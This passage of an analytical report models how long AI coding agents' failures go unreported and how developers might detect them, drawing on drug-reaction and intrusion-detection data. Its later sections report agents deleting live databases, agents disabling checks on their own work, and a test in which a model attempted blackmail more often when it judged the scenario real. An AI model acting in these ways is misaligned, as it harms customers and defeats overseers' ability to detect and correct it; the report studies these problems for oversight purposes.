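Anthropic's servers kept sending requests to the wrong machines while the company worked out whether the complaints of August 2025 pointed to a real problem. A fault keeps doing harm until the developer learns of it, and the amount of harm depends on how often the fault occurs and how many of the affected customers manage to report it. No developer appears to have published either number. The model below does not come from a published source and has not been tested against data, and its examples use assumed inputs.

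### A model of the wait

Suppose a fault makes an agent fail L times a day, counting all customers together. Each failure has a chance p of ending as a report that the developer receives. This is the reporting probability (in the earlier formula about checking bills, p had a narrower meaning), and it is the product of four chances:

p = chance of noticing × chance of blaming the agent × chance of reporting × chance that the report arrives

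If customers notice half of the failures, blame the agent for half of those and report one in ten of those, and 40% of the reports reach the developer, then the developer learns about 1% of failures, so p is 1%. Doubling any of the four chances doubles p. If a product builder passed on twice as many support tickets to the model developer, p would rise as much as if customers noticed twice as many failures, and forwarding more tickets is probably easier.

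The developer receives L × p reports a day on average. If it acts once it has k similar reports, then on average

wait = k / (L × p)

failures by then = k / p

Having more users shortens the delay but doesn't change the number of failures before the developer acts. A product with twice as many users has twice as many failures and reports each day, so the developer acts in half the time, after the same number of failures.

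Customers also take time to notice a failure, and the developer takes time to confirm it. If these delays total D days, the fault causes another L × D failures in that time. This additional number does grow with the number of users.

Suppose a coding agent runs one million sessions a day and a failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions, so L is 10. The developer acts after three similar reports, and the lag is 14 days.

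| Assumptions | Wait for three reports | Failures by then | Wait including the lag | Failures including the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million sessions a day, p = 1% | 30 days | 300 | 44 days | 440 |
| One million sessions a day, p = 0.1% | 300 days | 3,000 | 314 days | 3,140 |
| Two million sessions a day, p = 1% | 15 days | 300 | 29 days | 580 |

Doubling the number of users shortens the delay from 44 days to 29 but raises the number of failures from 440 to 580, because twice as many occur on each day of the lag. With these values of p, k and D, the two parts of the delay are equal at about 21 failures a day. A developer prevents more harm by getting more reports if the rate is below that, and by confirming reports faster if it is above.

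The figures are averages. In the first row, the third report would arrive between day 8 and day 63 nine times out of ten, so chance alone could make it three weeks earlier or a month later than average.

When p is low, the developer also loses evidence. At 1%, reports arrive about ten days apart, so if customers complain promptly, a developer that keeps transcripts for 30 days will usually still have the first session when the third report arrives. At 0.1%, reports arrive about 100 days apart, and the developer will have deleted the earlier sessions unless the customers sent them through a feedback command.

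Three reports are enough only if somebody recognises that they describe the same fault. The fault in the first row produces one complaint every ten days. According to the formula for spotting a rise above the usual level, staff who watched only the total number of complaints, normally 400 a day, would take 360,000 days, or nearly a thousand years, to notice it.

### What complaint-driven fixes leave behind

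Suppose an agent has two faults that each cause 1,000 failures a month. One makes it delete files that customers soon miss, and customers report 10% of these failures. The other makes it rent oversized servers, and customers report only 0.1% of these failures. The developer therefore receives 100 reports a month about deleted files and one about servers.

After the developer fixes the deletions, complaints fall from 101 a month to one, but failures fall only from 2,000 to 1,000. Anyone who judged the agent by complaints alone would think it had almost no faults.

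Adjusting for under-reporting may not help. Suppose the developer once checked a sample of sessions and correctly found that customers reported about 5% of all failures while both faults were active. After the fix, it would multiply its one remaining complaint a month by 20 and estimate 20 failures a month, when there are 1,000. The estimate is too low because the fix removed the failures that customers were more likely to report.

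The same thing happens over many rounds of fixes. Each round removes the faults that draw the most complaints, so the failures that remain are increasingly the ones customers don't notice or don't blame on the agent. Complaints also distort priorities, because the server fault would have to be 100 times as common as the deletions to produce as many complaints.

### What medicine suggests about the reporting probability

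Nobody appears to have measured p for AI agents, since that would require finding the failures that customers did not report. Medical researchers have long measured something similar for drug side effects. Health professionals can report suspected side effects (adverse drug reactions) to a national authority. Researchers search intensively for these reactions in a hospital or general practice and compare what they find with the reports.

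Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. That corresponds to a p of 6%, with a range from 2% to 18%. A developer that needs three reports would get the third after 50 failures at the median p, and after 17 to 150 failures across the range.

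Newer papers mostly repeat the older figures. *Hospital Pharmacists' Perspectives on Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, from 2025, puts the share of adverse drug reactions that go unreported at up to 95%, and *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites Hazell and Shakir. The rate may well still be high, but repeating the older figures isn't new evidence that it is.

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report more serious reactions more often. In the general-practice studies that compared the two, the median unreported share was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, so p rose from 5% to 20%. In the hospital studies, the share stayed at 95% even for serious reactions. Reporting rates can evidently differ widely even for similar harms. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening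 condition in which the skin peels away. The national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases over six years. A study at a single Australian centre found reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

The rates also vary between types of reaction, which supports the example of the two faults. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared British hospital admissions from 1996 to 2000 with reports to the Yellow Card scheme, the national reporting system. Across 20 types of reaction, the number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of admissions. A figure above 100% means that the hospital records were incomplete too. The authority received no reports of some reactions, so a count of reports would have made them look harmless.

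*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, a survey of 132 health professionals, helps to separate the four chances. Of the 55 who had never reported a reaction, 43 said they would have done so if they had recognised one. Of the 77 who had reported at least once, 39 said they always did. So some reactions go unreported because nobody recognises them, and others because professionals suspect them but don't report them. People tend to describe their own habits generously, so the true share who always report may be lower.

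The comparison with AI agents is weak in several ways. Doctors and pharmacists are trained to consider side effects, and they report to an authority that doesn't sell the drug. An agent's customers have neither the training nor such an authority, which suggests a lower p. Customers' reasons for silence also differ. A 2009 review tied under-reporting in medicine to professionals' knowledge and attitudes, and *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) set out to update that review. A company with a confidentiality clause or an embarrassing lack of backups has reasons that training can't remove.

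A drug's side effect can look like the illness itself, but a programmer who sees an agent delete a folder knows what did it and can send the session within seconds. For failures like that, p could be well above 6%. For an oversized server, it could be far below 0.1%, because the medical studies count only reactions that careful researchers could detect, and nobody has searched customers' cloud accounts that carefully. The 1% in the worked example is therefore a guess and could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

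### What network intrusions suggest about the lag

Security firms measure "dwell time", the period that an intruder spends in a company's network before anyone detects it. This is a rough guide to how long an organisation can overlook a problem in its own systems. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the Google-owned firm's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before, so the worked example uses 14 days.

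Delays vary widely around the median. The median was 122 days in cases of espionage and in those where North Koreans had obtained jobs as remote IT workers. At ten failures a day, a delay that long would add 1,220 failures. Intrusions using a stealthy program that Mandiant calls BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that after intrusions that long, companies that keep logs for the standard 90 days can't discover how the intruder got in. The Azure customer had the same problem on a smaller scale.

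Companies found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attackers did in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, where attackers need the victim to know so that they get paid, they gave notice 44% of the time. A repost on longform.social, a weak source, gives a median dwell time of 25 days when an outsider raised the alarm and nine when the company found the intruder itself. If those figures are right, intruders went undetected nearly three times as long when companies depended on outsiders, though companies may also be less likely to find the harder cases themselves.

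The comparison can make the delay for agents look longer or shorter than it is. Intruders hide on purpose, while an agent that rents the wrong server is named on the bill. But companies employ security staff and buy software to look for intruders, and few have anyone who looks for the mistakes of an agent they chose to install. Mandiant's sample also omits intrusions that nobody detected or that did not lead to an investigation.

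Dwell time also ends when the victim finds out, so it covers only the first two waits in the detection window. The 14-day figure is therefore too low for the whole lag when a failure is silent, though it is too high when a customer's database disappears.

### Delays in the known cases

The dates for Replit come from SFist and California Insider, and those for PocketOS come from 6abc and the founder's post. The Azure case comes from Al Hasan and Biswas. The rest come from Anthropic's post-mortems of 2025 and 2026.

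| Case | Time until the customer noticed | Time until the company responsible knew or acted |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | Within about a day | Contacted the customer the day he posted; replied in public 2 days after the post |
| Cursor's agent deletes PocketOS's database, April 2026 | Minutes | Railway, the host: 10 minutes. Cursor and Anthropic: unknown |
| Claude Code sets up an oversized Azure database | 6 months | Unknown |
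| Anthropic misroutes requests, August 2025 | Days, for the earliest complaints | About 3 weeks to an investigation, 30 days to a fix, 44 days until the fix was everywhere |
| Stray foreign characters in Claude's answers, August 2025 | Not stated | 8 days to a reversal |
| Claude Code's default effort lowered, March 2026 | "Soon after" | 34 days to a reversal |
| Claude Code deletes the model's reasoning, March 2026 | Not stated | 15 days to a fix, with over a week to confirm the cause |
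| Claude Code's instruction to be brief, April 2026 | Not stated | 4 days to a reversal |

The table has only one silent failure by an agent, and nobody has said when, or whether, Anthropic's staff learned of it. The delays were shortest when founders posted to large audiences on X. The five faults at Anthropic were not misconduct by a model, so these cases can't give an average delay for agents' misconduct.

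They do allow a rough check of the formula. The misrouting initially affected about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. If the model received a million requests a day and 1% of the bad answers led to a report, the formula would predict a third report within an hour, yet Anthropic took about three weeks to open an investigation. It probably had plenty of reports by then but could not tell them from the usual complaints. For a fault with no distinctive symptom, the formula gives a minimum wait, and the actual wait can be hundreds of times longer.

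The Replit case fits the model better, with k equal to 1, because a single report from a prominent customer was enough. If ordinary customers had reported such deletions 1% of the time, an average of 99 deletions would have gone unreported before the first report. There is no evidence that this happened at Replit.

### Limits of the model

The model treats reports as independent, but they aren't. Once a post like the one about PocketOS spreads, other customers recognise the problem and report it too, so a long silence can end in a burst of complaints. Failures also cluster. If a fault occurs only with an unusual database and one company runs most of those databases, the length of the delay depends almost entirely on whether that company complains. The model's average number of failures before the third report may therefore be about right, but the actual number could be far from it.

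A single lag of D days is also a simplification, because customers notice misbehavior at different speeds. If most take months to notice but a few check every day, reports from those few will start the investigation, and the average lag will overstate the delay. Having some careful customers therefore shortens the delay, provided their complaints reach the developer.

Developers also release new models while the reports accumulate. Anthropic brought Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February 2026 and released Opus 4.7 on 16 April. A fault that takes 300 days to produce three reports could persist through several models, and staff might treat each report as a problem with a model they had already replaced. They might be right, since a new model can remove a fault that nobody identified.

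Customers probably report severe failures more often than minor ones, as general practitioners seem to do. If p rises from 5% to 20%, the number of failures before the third report falls from 60 to 15. But customers may not notice a severe failure, as is often the case with insecure code.

The model also counts every failure equally, although misnaming 300 files does less harm than losing a company's only copy of its customer records. Applying the share of GitHub issues that Al Hasan and Biswas rated critical gives an estimate of about 80 irreversible failures among the 300 in the first example. Applying the share of failures in Tang and colleagues' session logs that caused hard-to-reverse damage gives fewer than one. Users had noticed all the failures in both studies, so neither share necessarily applies to unnoticed failures.

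A developer can decide to act on the first report of a failure that destroys data. But if p, the chance that a failure is reported, is 1%, that report would come after an average of 100 failures.

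## Whether more autonomous agents will lengthen the delay

Developers will probably hear about failures later as agents become more autonomous, but this isn't certain. People watch an agent less closely when it works overnight or alongside a dozen others, which probably lowers p, the chance that a failure leads to a report, and lengthens D, the time it takes to notice and confirm a failure. But agents that do more work probably also fail more often in total, which raises L, the number of failures a day, and shortens the wait for enough similar reports.

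No published study appears to compare how long misbehavior goes undetected in more and less autonomous agents. The available evidence covers autonomy and detection time separately, mostly for coding agents.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

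For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers agreed to log their work with agents. These volunteers are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Some of the sessions Tang and colleagues studied come from the same collection, so the two studies overlap.

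| Measure | Claude Code users, September 2025 to February 2026 | SWE-chat volunteers, February to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | From under 25 minutes to over 45 | 55 minutes |
| User interrupts the agent | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 4.5% of turns |
| User objects after the agent has finished | No figure | 45.7% of turns |
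| Agent stops to ask a question | More than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest | About 3% of turns |
| Agent runs without any approval steps | About 20% of sessions for new users, over 40% for experienced ones | No figure |

Even the longest turns are far shorter than the "time horizons" published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic quotes METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and Baumann and colleagues quote 12 hours for more recent agents. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

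METR's time horizons suggest that customers could give agents much larger jobs than they do now, and larger jobs are harder to check. The horizons don't show that customers leave agents alone for 12 hours, because a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and an agent may finish a 12-hour task in much less time. METR also tests models in an idealised setting, where no user interrupts and mistakes have no consequences.

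Longer runs alone add little to the detection delay. If a run grows from one hour to ten, a user who reads the result afterwards notices a failure at most nine hours later, which is small compared with a delay of weeks. The delay grows much more if the agent produces more than the user is willing to read.

A single instruction can already lead an agent to do a lot of work. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) reports 761 million model calls in 13 million sessions, or about 59 per session, in a sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026. Almost every model call came with a tool call, and users sent few messages in between.

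### Whether people still notice

Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic found that experienced users turned off all approvals about twice as often as new users but also interrupted the agent more often. It concluded that experienced users supervise by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, they may be no less likely than new users to notice a failure.

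Interruptions per turn aren't enough to answer this, however. An agent that needs no approvals may take many more actions in a turn, so interruptions per action could fall while interruptions per turn rise. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

Users also interrupt mainly over things they can see. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who doesn't know cloud prices would have no reason to interrupt an agent setting up an oversized database.

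People are also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

Baumann and colleagues looked at sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users objected about as often in these sessions as in others, so people who leave nearly all the coding to an agent still supervise it.

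But they miss things. Baumann and colleagues scanned the code for known types of security weakness and found 0.47 new ones per 1,000 lines in these sessions, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code themselves. Scanners raise false alarms, and the projects may have differed in other ways. Still, the users let through nearly four times as many suspected weaknesses per line while objecting just as often. Insecure code usually works, and the users were probably objecting to features that visibly failed.

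Scheduled agents get the least attention. Anthropic found that the most autonomous uses of its API included routine checks of system health, automatic meeting reminders, cryptocurrency trading and agents that watch a mailbox and alert staff to urgent messages. It rated the risk of these uses as low on average. But if the mailbox agent misses an urgent message, staff see no alert, as on any day without urgent mail. They learn of the failure when the sender complains, and they may blame the sender's email provider or a colleague.

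### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to human checking as agents produce more. It covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can examine before it goes into the product. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

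Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

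The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier size, so the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The number that received a human comment rose by about two-thirds, although their share fell.

These figures can go into the model of the delay if agents' faults grow in proportion to pull requests and only a reviewer who engages enough to comment will spot a silent fault. Both are strong assumptions. Under them, L rises 3.1-fold and p falls to 54% of its earlier value. Reports arrive about 1.7 times as fast, so the wait for a third report falls by about 40%, but the number of failures before that report, k / p, rises by 86%. The developer would hear sooner, but more damage would have been done by then.

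Automated review could reduce the damage, because a fault that an AI reviewer catches never harms the customer. But the agent's developer probably doesn't hear about the fault, because nobody has a reason to complain.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and AI-authored changes were no more likely than others to be merged. They warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A team undoes a change only after someone notices a problem, so the fall doesn't rule out an increase in unnoticed failures. They estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

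This company was unusually favourable to AI use, with no limits on spending on AI tools, so review may have changed less elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a weaker pattern in leading open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those written with it. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with AI itself. People reviewed under 30% of pull requests from accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

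Some staff at AI companies have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Boris Cherny, who describes Anthropic as working towards a stage where hundreds or thousands of agents run and people "monitor by exception". People who monitor this way look only when they get an alert, so a failure that doesn't trigger one would not prompt them to look.

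People who rely on agents may also become worse at recognising faults. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Such a developer would find it harder to notice an agent's mistake or tell it from their own.

### Blaming the right agent

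A customer with one agent usually knows what to blame. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, another agent that it started. The customer can still complain to the right company, since the agents are all part of one product.

Customers have more difficulty tracing a mistake when agents from different companies work on the same material. Suppose one company's agent summarises a database's documentation overnight and wrongly describes the customers table as test data. In the morning another company's agent reads the summary and deletes the table during a clean-up. The customer complains to the maker of the clean-up agent, whose staff see from the transcript that it acted on the information it had. They may close the complaint without the other company ever learning that its agent wrote a false summary.

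Model developers have trouble working out what happened in such cases. Anthropic says it can't reliably link separate API requests into one agent's session. When another company has built the agent, Anthropic can examine single actions but can't reconstruct the sequence that led to the failure.

Customers also throw away a lot of bad work without reporting it. Baumann and colleagues found that programmers deleted nearly 30% of the code that agents produced before saving the final version. Some will have complained to the agent, but the developer's staff seldom see those complaints. A customer who gets a bad result may simply run the agent again if doing so costs almost nothing.

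### Reasons to expect a shorter delay

More customers are using agents, so a common fault should produce reports sooner. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues detected coding agents in about 72% of projects created after August 2025, against 26% of older ones (*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, 2026). Many of the newer projects build AI tools, so the 72% figure probably overstates adoption among software projects generally. People are also spending more time with agents. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool.

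Better records also help. The logging tool behind SWE-chat saves each session in the customer's own repository and marks which lines the agent wrote. A customer who discovers a fault six months later can trace it to a session and still send the transcript, which a developer on standard terms would have deleted by then. This makes it easier both to blame the agent and to confirm what happened, but only if the customer installed the tool beforehand.

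Developers are also heavy users of their own agents. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. When a model deletes files at the company that trained it, the affected employee will almost certainly report it to colleagues who can fix it, and the transcript will be available. This would shorten the delay for any fault that shows up in the company's own work. It helps less with faults that depend on customers' systems, and staff who no longer read code will miss some silent faults. Anthropic's own use of Claude Code also did not reproduce the problems that customers reported in March 2026.

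An agent with more freedom can also do damage that is too obvious to miss, as happened at PocketOS. If an agent does a whole job unsupervised, a mistake may ruin all of it, and the developer needs only one report of such a failure to act.

The evidence that newer agents admit their mistakes more often is weak, and the growing share of inaccurate self-reports in Tang and colleagues' sessions suggests, if anything, the opposite. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its attempts, so submission was not a reliable sign of success. Baumann and colleagues found that agents also rarely signal doubt by asking, stopping for a question in only about 3% of turns.

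### The delay and the harm can move in opposite directions

The next table applies several possible changes to the earlier example, in which the developer acts after three reports. As before, all the inputs are assumptions.

| Scenario | Failures a day | p | Lag | Total delay | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1% | 14 days | 44 days | 440 |
| Use doubles and customers report half as often | 20 | 0.5% | 14 days | 44 days | 880 |
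| Use triples and customers report half as often | 30 | 0.5% | 14 days | 34 days | 1,020 |
| Use doubles, customers report half as often and take twice as long to notice and confirm | 20 | 0.5% | 28 days | 58 days | 1,160 |
| Use doubles and customers report a fifth as often | 20 | 0.2% | 14 days | 89 days | 1,780 |
| Use stays the same and agents fail half as often | 5 | 1% | 14 days | 74 days | 370 |

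When use triples and customers report failures half as often, the delay falls by ten days but the number of failures more than doubles. A developer that tracked only the delay would think things had improved.

A longer delay doesn't always mean that supervision has failed. When agents fail half as often, the delay grows by a month because reports of a rarer fault take longer to accumulate, but fewer customers are harmed. This may already be happening for some faults. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of times staff stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

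The claim that autonomy lengthens the delay is strongest for silent failures. People review less of what agents do, object at the same rate even though the code is less secure, and leave some agents unwatched, all of which suggest a lower p for these failures. The delay would then grow unless use increased enough to offset the lower p, and nobody has measured either change for a single fault. There is less reason to expect p to fall for visible failures, because a customer will notice a missing database however long the agent ran. Wider use should therefore shorten the delay for those failures.

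Most of this evidence comes from software, where a customer can run the code and see whether it works. Nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's output may take considerable effort in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Customers there might notice fewer failures, but they might also hand over work more cautiously.

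### Misbehaviour that depends on being unobserved

So far, failures have happened whether or not anyone was watching. A model might instead misbehave mainly where people are unlikely to notice. This would be worse for a developer that relies on complaints, because most failures would occur where p is close to zero.

Suppose customers watch one session in ten closely and report 10% of the failures in those sessions, but report 0.05% of the failures in the other nine. A fault that causes ten failures a day, spread evenly across all sessions, produces a third report after about 29 days and 290 failures. If the same ten failures a day happen only in unwatched sessions, the third report comes after 600 days and 6,000 failures.

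The developer's best evidence, the sessions that customers send in through a feedback command, would also mislead it. Those sessions come mostly from people who were paying attention, and the model behaves well in them. If customers watched a larger share of their sessions, the model would misbehave less, but complaints would be no more informative about the unwatched sessions. The Loss of Control Observatory couldn't find the problem either.

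Some experimental evidence suggests that models can behave differently when they treat a situation as a test. In a 2025 experiment set in an invented company, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was a test. The scenario was contrived, and what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour. The result is a reason to doubt that good behaviour in tests will carry over to customers' systems, but it doesn't establish that any model looks for customers whose systems aren't monitored.

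Evidence from real work concerns a related behaviour called "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its own work without the user's permission. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis that found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. In some cases, the agent had reasoned that it should leave a check in place and then disabled it anyway. The analysts attributed many of the severe cases to overeagerness, because the agents described the checks as excessive for a small change. One user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases, so the 1.9% may not hold for other users.

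These agents reduced scrutiny of their work, but they did so in sessions that users were logging, and there is no sign that they chose those sessions because nobody was looking. Still, a customer is less likely to notice a later failure once the agent has disabled the test that would have caught it. No published case appears to show a deployed agent selectively harming customers based on whether they would notice. That is weak reassurance, because complaints would be unlikely to reveal such a case.

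A model's failures could also become mostly hidden even if the model cannot tell when it is being watched. If a developer trains a model on users' ratings and corrects the faults they report, errors that users miss would go uncorrected and make up a growing share of those that remain. To a customer this would look the same as deliberate concealment, but the remedies would differ. The developer could correct these errors by checking the work more thoroughly during training, whereas a model that recognised those checks might behave well only while they lasted.

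## How a developer can learn of failures without a complaint

If agents fail mostly where nobody is watching, developers will learn of a shrinking share of the failures from complaints. A developer can also search for failures itself, or arrange for software, the agent or the customer to report them routinely. These methods need different data, and few work for customers who use Bedrock or an open-weight model.

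| Method | Data it needs | Settings it covers | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers | The text of sessions as it passes through the servers | Hosted products and the developer's API; on Bedrock only AWS could run them | Software reads everything, and staff may read what it flags |
| Aggregate analysis | A large sample of stored sessions | Hosted products and the API, except under zero data retention | A model reads the sample; staff see summaries |
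| Transcripts that customers share | Whole sessions | Any, if the customer agrees | High for the sessions shared, which may contain other people's data |
| Telemetry from the harness | Counts of events such as errors, deletions and restores | Any in which the harness can contact its maker | Low |
| The agent's own error reports | The session in progress | Any in which the harness gives the agent a way to send them | Low for fixed categories, high for free text |
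| Incident reports from customers | The customer's account and logs | All four | The customer decides what to send |

### Classifiers on traffic

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers layer classifiers, which are programs that read text and label it. Fast filters screen prompts and outputs as they pass. Slower classifiers examine what the filters flagged, and offline monitors periodically search the logs for failures that the fast filters can't detect.

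Most of these tools look for harmful users, but a classifier can also monitor the agent. After Claude broke into real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment or reach the internet unexpectedly. It can block an action and alert a person, according to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*. Detecting misbehavior is easier in a test, where any contact with an outside company is wrong. In a customer's system, the customer may have wanted a table deleted, so the classifier has to compare the agent's command with the customer's request.

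When failures are rare, the sessions a classifier flags will often be harmless. Suppose customers run a million sessions a day and a fault damages ten of them. A classifier that catches 80% of these failures and wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day and 8 true ones. If each alert takes ten minutes to read, reading them all would take 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight hours each.

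A developer can find failures by reading only a sample of a classifier's alerts. One person who reads a random 5% of them, about 50 a day, finds a real case every two and a half days on average. The third case turns up after about a week, when 75 failures have occurred. If the developer instead waits for complaints, and 1% of failures lead to one, the third complaint arrives after 30 days and 300 failures. These inputs are assumptions, but they suggest that even a poor classifier can reveal failures sooner than complaints when somebody reads a sample of its alerts.

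Failures are harder to detect when the transcript shows nothing unusual. If the classifier therefore recognises only 2% of oversized servers, the same reviewer finds a third case after 300 days and 3,000 failures. That is no better than relying on complaints when customers report one failure in a thousand.

Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which automated monitors missed 38.3% of the incidents, which people reported instead. Monitors probably miss a larger share of an agent's mistakes, because those may not produce the countable errors that an interrupted service does. The 38.3% figure excludes incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

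### Aggregate analysis and Anthropic's 2026 pilot

Developers can also study many sessions at once without a person reading any of them. Anthropic does this with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. Software groups similar answers, Claude writes a short description of each group, and the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic can analyze whole Claude Code sessions this way, but it can't reliably do so for agents that other companies build on its API.

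Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applied the method to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated how often people achieved what they set out to do. A developer could use such estimates to spot a fall in the success rate after a new release. But a session looks like a success if the user is satisfied, even if it leaves them with an oversized database.

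Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that year, which opened the tool to Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR. Each designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received only the groups of conversations and their sizes, and Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that would help people break its rules.

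METR studied Claude Code using a sample from before and after the release of a new Claude model. It compared Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI with how long the task actually took. According to METR's early results, newer models save considerably more time than older ones. METR also checked the estimates against developers' known completion times from an earlier study, and the two correlated. As of early December 2026, Anthropic still listed METR's write-up as unfinished.

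These results measure speed, not how often Claude Code misbehaves. They could even hide some misbehaviour, because an agent that finishes early and leaves insecure code behind appears to have saved time. The Stanford group's finding has more to do with harm. In over half of the conversations the group studied, people gave Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo. But those conversations took place in the Claude app, not with a coding agent.

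According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the pilot used only conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans, and none from Team, Enterprise or API customers. METR's sessions also came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The sample therefore included almost nothing from agents that companies run on their own production systems, or from products such as Replit's that other firms build on Claude.

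Even a sample that included companies would miss rare faults, because the tool drops small groups of conversations to protect privacy. A failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions would occur only two or three times in 250,000. If the minimum group size were 50 conversations, Anthropic would need about five million sessions to see the fault. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially following an audit by researchers at Imperial College London, which will make rare faults even harder to detect. The auditors could not identify any users in two weeks, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project through distinctive phrases in the group's description.

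The wording of a question can also lead Claude to report problems that don't exist. If Claude must name a fault in every conversation, it will name one, however small, so Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable". Such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that are more casual than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions for this reason.

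The pilot began in February and Anthropic published it in August, which is too slow to catch a fault. Anthropic's own staff can move faster because they can revise a question repeatedly without a privacy review before each release. Anthropic already passes groups about users breaking rules to its Safeguards team. It could likewise send groups about lost files or false reports of success to the engineers responsible for the agent.

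### Transcripts that customers share

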